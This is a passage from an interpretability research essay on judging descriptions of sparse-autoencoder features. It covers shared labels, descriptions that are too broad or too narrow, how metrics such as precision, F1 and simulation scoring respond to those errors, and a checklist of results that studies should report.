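Here *N* is the number of features and *n*_a is the number with label *a*. Identifying one of 722 features takes 9.50 bits. The labels provide 6.65 bits on average, leaving 2.85 bits of uncertainty, equivalent to choosing among about seven features. The label "plural nouns", which 101 features share, accounts for about a third of that uncertainty (101/722 × log₂ 101, or 0.93 bits).

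Some of the shared labels are harmless because the features can be told apart by location. The "plural nouns" features, for example, are spread across 18 locations in the two models. But each location still has more than five of them on average, and all ten features labeled "she" are in the same location. The collection also concentrates on grammar, especially singular and plural, so features in an ordinary SAE might share labels less often.

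However, McCann counted only identical labels. "Plural nouns" also covers "plural animate nouns" (36 features) and "plural inanimate nouns" (19 features). A describer who wrote "plural nouns" for all 156 features would pass subset match on every one.

Most accuracy tests don't detect this, because they look at one unit at a time. McCann proposes a test that compares each unit with its nearest neighbours:

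1. Find the other units that fire on the most similar inputs.
2. For each neighbour, collect texts on which only one of the two units fires.
3. Have a judge rate how well the description fits each text.
4. Calculate how often the texts that activate the described unit get higher ratings than those that activate the neighbour.

In the test, which McCann hasn't yet run, a description that fits both units equally well should score about 0.5. The test would therefore give low scores to units that do the same thing, even if their descriptions were perfect. Zhang and Wang found that some SAEs contain near-duplicate features, so a shared label isn't always the describer's mistake.

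### Which accuracy scores notice the wrong level of detail

Accuracy scores can also fail to detect when a description is too broad or too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues test scores for this in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. They take a concept that fits a neuron well and label extra, random inputs as examples of it, which makes the concept too broad. In a separate test, they remove correct labels, which makes it too narrow. A useful score should fall in both tests.

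The table applies the same idea to an invented unit that fires on 100 of 100,000 inputs. The broad description fits those 100 and 100 others, while the narrow description fits only 50 of the 100. A perfect description would score 1 on every measure.

| Measure | Too broad | Too narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Precision | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Jaccard index | 0.50 | 0.50 |
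| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Share of all inputs classified correctly | 0.999 | 0.9995 |
| Average of the shares correct among firing and non-firing inputs | 0.9995 | 0.75 |

Both errors lower F1, the Jaccard index and correlation, but each error lowers only one of recall and precision. The share classified correctly is useless for a unit that fires this rarely. The measure in the last row barely changes for the broad description, though it looks fairer, because the 100 extra inputs are a small part of the 99,900 on which the unit doesn't fire.

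Even F1 is barely lower for a broad description if the test uses equal numbers of firing and non-firing inputs, as the dog and animal example showed. For this rarer unit, a sample with 100 of each has only about a one-in-ten chance of including any of the extra inputs that fit the broad description. If it includes none, the broad description gets a perfect score on every measure in the table.

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, deal with this by searching for sentences that resemble the activating ones but do not activate the feature. For the feature that fires on "Tom" after "Hello", one such sentence might be "Goodbye Tom". They report that these closer comparisons expose biases in existing methods, including a tendency to produce overly broad explanations.

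Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, use several scores because a description can fail in different ways:

- *Clarity* measures whether texts written from the description activate the unit more than ordinary texts do.
- *Responsiveness* measures whether natural texts that express the concept activate it more than those that don't.
- *Purity* measures whether strong activations occur only with the concept.
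- *Faithfulness* measures whether changing the unit's activation makes the model write more about the concept.

In their examples, a description that was much too broad had low responsiveness and purity. When a unit had several meanings, a description that gave only the main one had low purity. But for a unit that responds to the phrase "under someone's belt", the description "belt" lowered only clarity. Texts written about belts would mostly concern clothing, whereas the natural texts in the test probably contained few mentions of belts outside that phrase. Any one of the scores could therefore miss that a description is too broad.

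Puri and colleagues also criticise simulation scoring, a popular measure in which a language model predicts activations from a description and researchers correlate the predictions with the real activations. They say it tends to favour broad descriptions. In their test on Llama-3.1-8B, choosing the 10% of units with the best simulation scores barely improved clarity and responsiveness and made purity worse. NeuronScope chooses its final descriptions with a similar score, so some of them may be too broad.

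A high score might not depend on the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) found patterns that give away the answers in the test data from three of four public scoring systems. In one test, a judge decides whether the marked words in a text fit the description. A simple rule ignored the description, answered yes whenever the ninth token was marked, and was right almost every time. A language-model judge might not use this clue, but researchers can check by giving it descriptions of the wrong units. If the scores stay high, the test isn't measuring the descriptions.

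Low accuracy can also result from the unit itself. In the audit, the top examples for 155 features had nothing obvious in common, so no short description would have worked well for them.

### When subset match is enough

For some purposes, the level of detail doesn't matter much. Someone searching a large SAE for features related to medicine wants to find "drug names", "hospital procedures" and "medical text", and can examine each candidate later. Checking an overly broad description takes a few minutes, but rejecting it could mean missing a relevant feature. Subset match is sensible for this kind of search, provided that it excludes catch-all terms and is reported with a chance baseline.

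Subset match also has an advantage when the references are unreliable about detail. Exact match penalises "forever" for being more precise than its reference. If researchers trust the references only to get the topic right, they shouldn't penalise a new description for being more or less detailed.

The level of detail does matter for the following uses:

- **Predicting when a unit fires.** In the earlier example, "animal" led to 192 false predictions for a unit that fires mostly on dogs.
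- **Editing a unit.** Someone who switches off a "third-person singular verbs" feature to study grammar may affect little except film titles containing "Hates". Even an accurate description of when a unit fires may not predict what happens when researchers change it, so they need to test the effect separately.
- **Telling similar units apart.** "Plural nouns" is no help in choosing among the features that share that label, and a broader description would fit even more of them.

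### Reading the scores together

The table below shows how to interpret the results for one pair of descriptions, a new one and a reference. "Accuracy" means how well the new description predicts the unit's behaviour on inputs not used to write it, including near misses. The table has six rows instead of eight because every exact match is also a subset match.

| Exact match | Subset match | Accuracy | Most likely explanation |
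|---|---|---|---|
| pass | pass | high | Both descriptions are right, although they may also fit other units. |
| pass | pass | low | Both contain the same mistake or are too broad, or the unit has no simple pattern. |
| fail | pass | high | The new description has about the right level of detail, and the reference is too broad or too narrow. |
| fail | pass | low | The new description may have the right topic but the wrong level of detail. Low precision suggests that it is too broad, and low recall that it is too narrow. |
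| fail | fail | high | The reference is wrong or names a different trigger. |
| fail | fail | low | The new description is wrong or misses most of the triggers, or the unit has no simple pattern. The reference still needs its own test. |

A study that uses agreement to support claims about units should report:

- where the references came from, what share of them a person found accurate, and how many units the researchers excluded
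- which inputs each describer saw, and whether the same model filtered the references and judged agreement
- how many pairs were equivalent, broader, narrower, overlapping or unrelated, with the rates for shuffled pairs
- precision and recall for both descriptions, on inputs in their natural proportions and separately on near misses
- the accuracy scores when each unit has another unit's description
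- how many units share each description
- separate results for the units that contribute most to the model's activations, which Zhang and Wang found to be less interpretable than the rest
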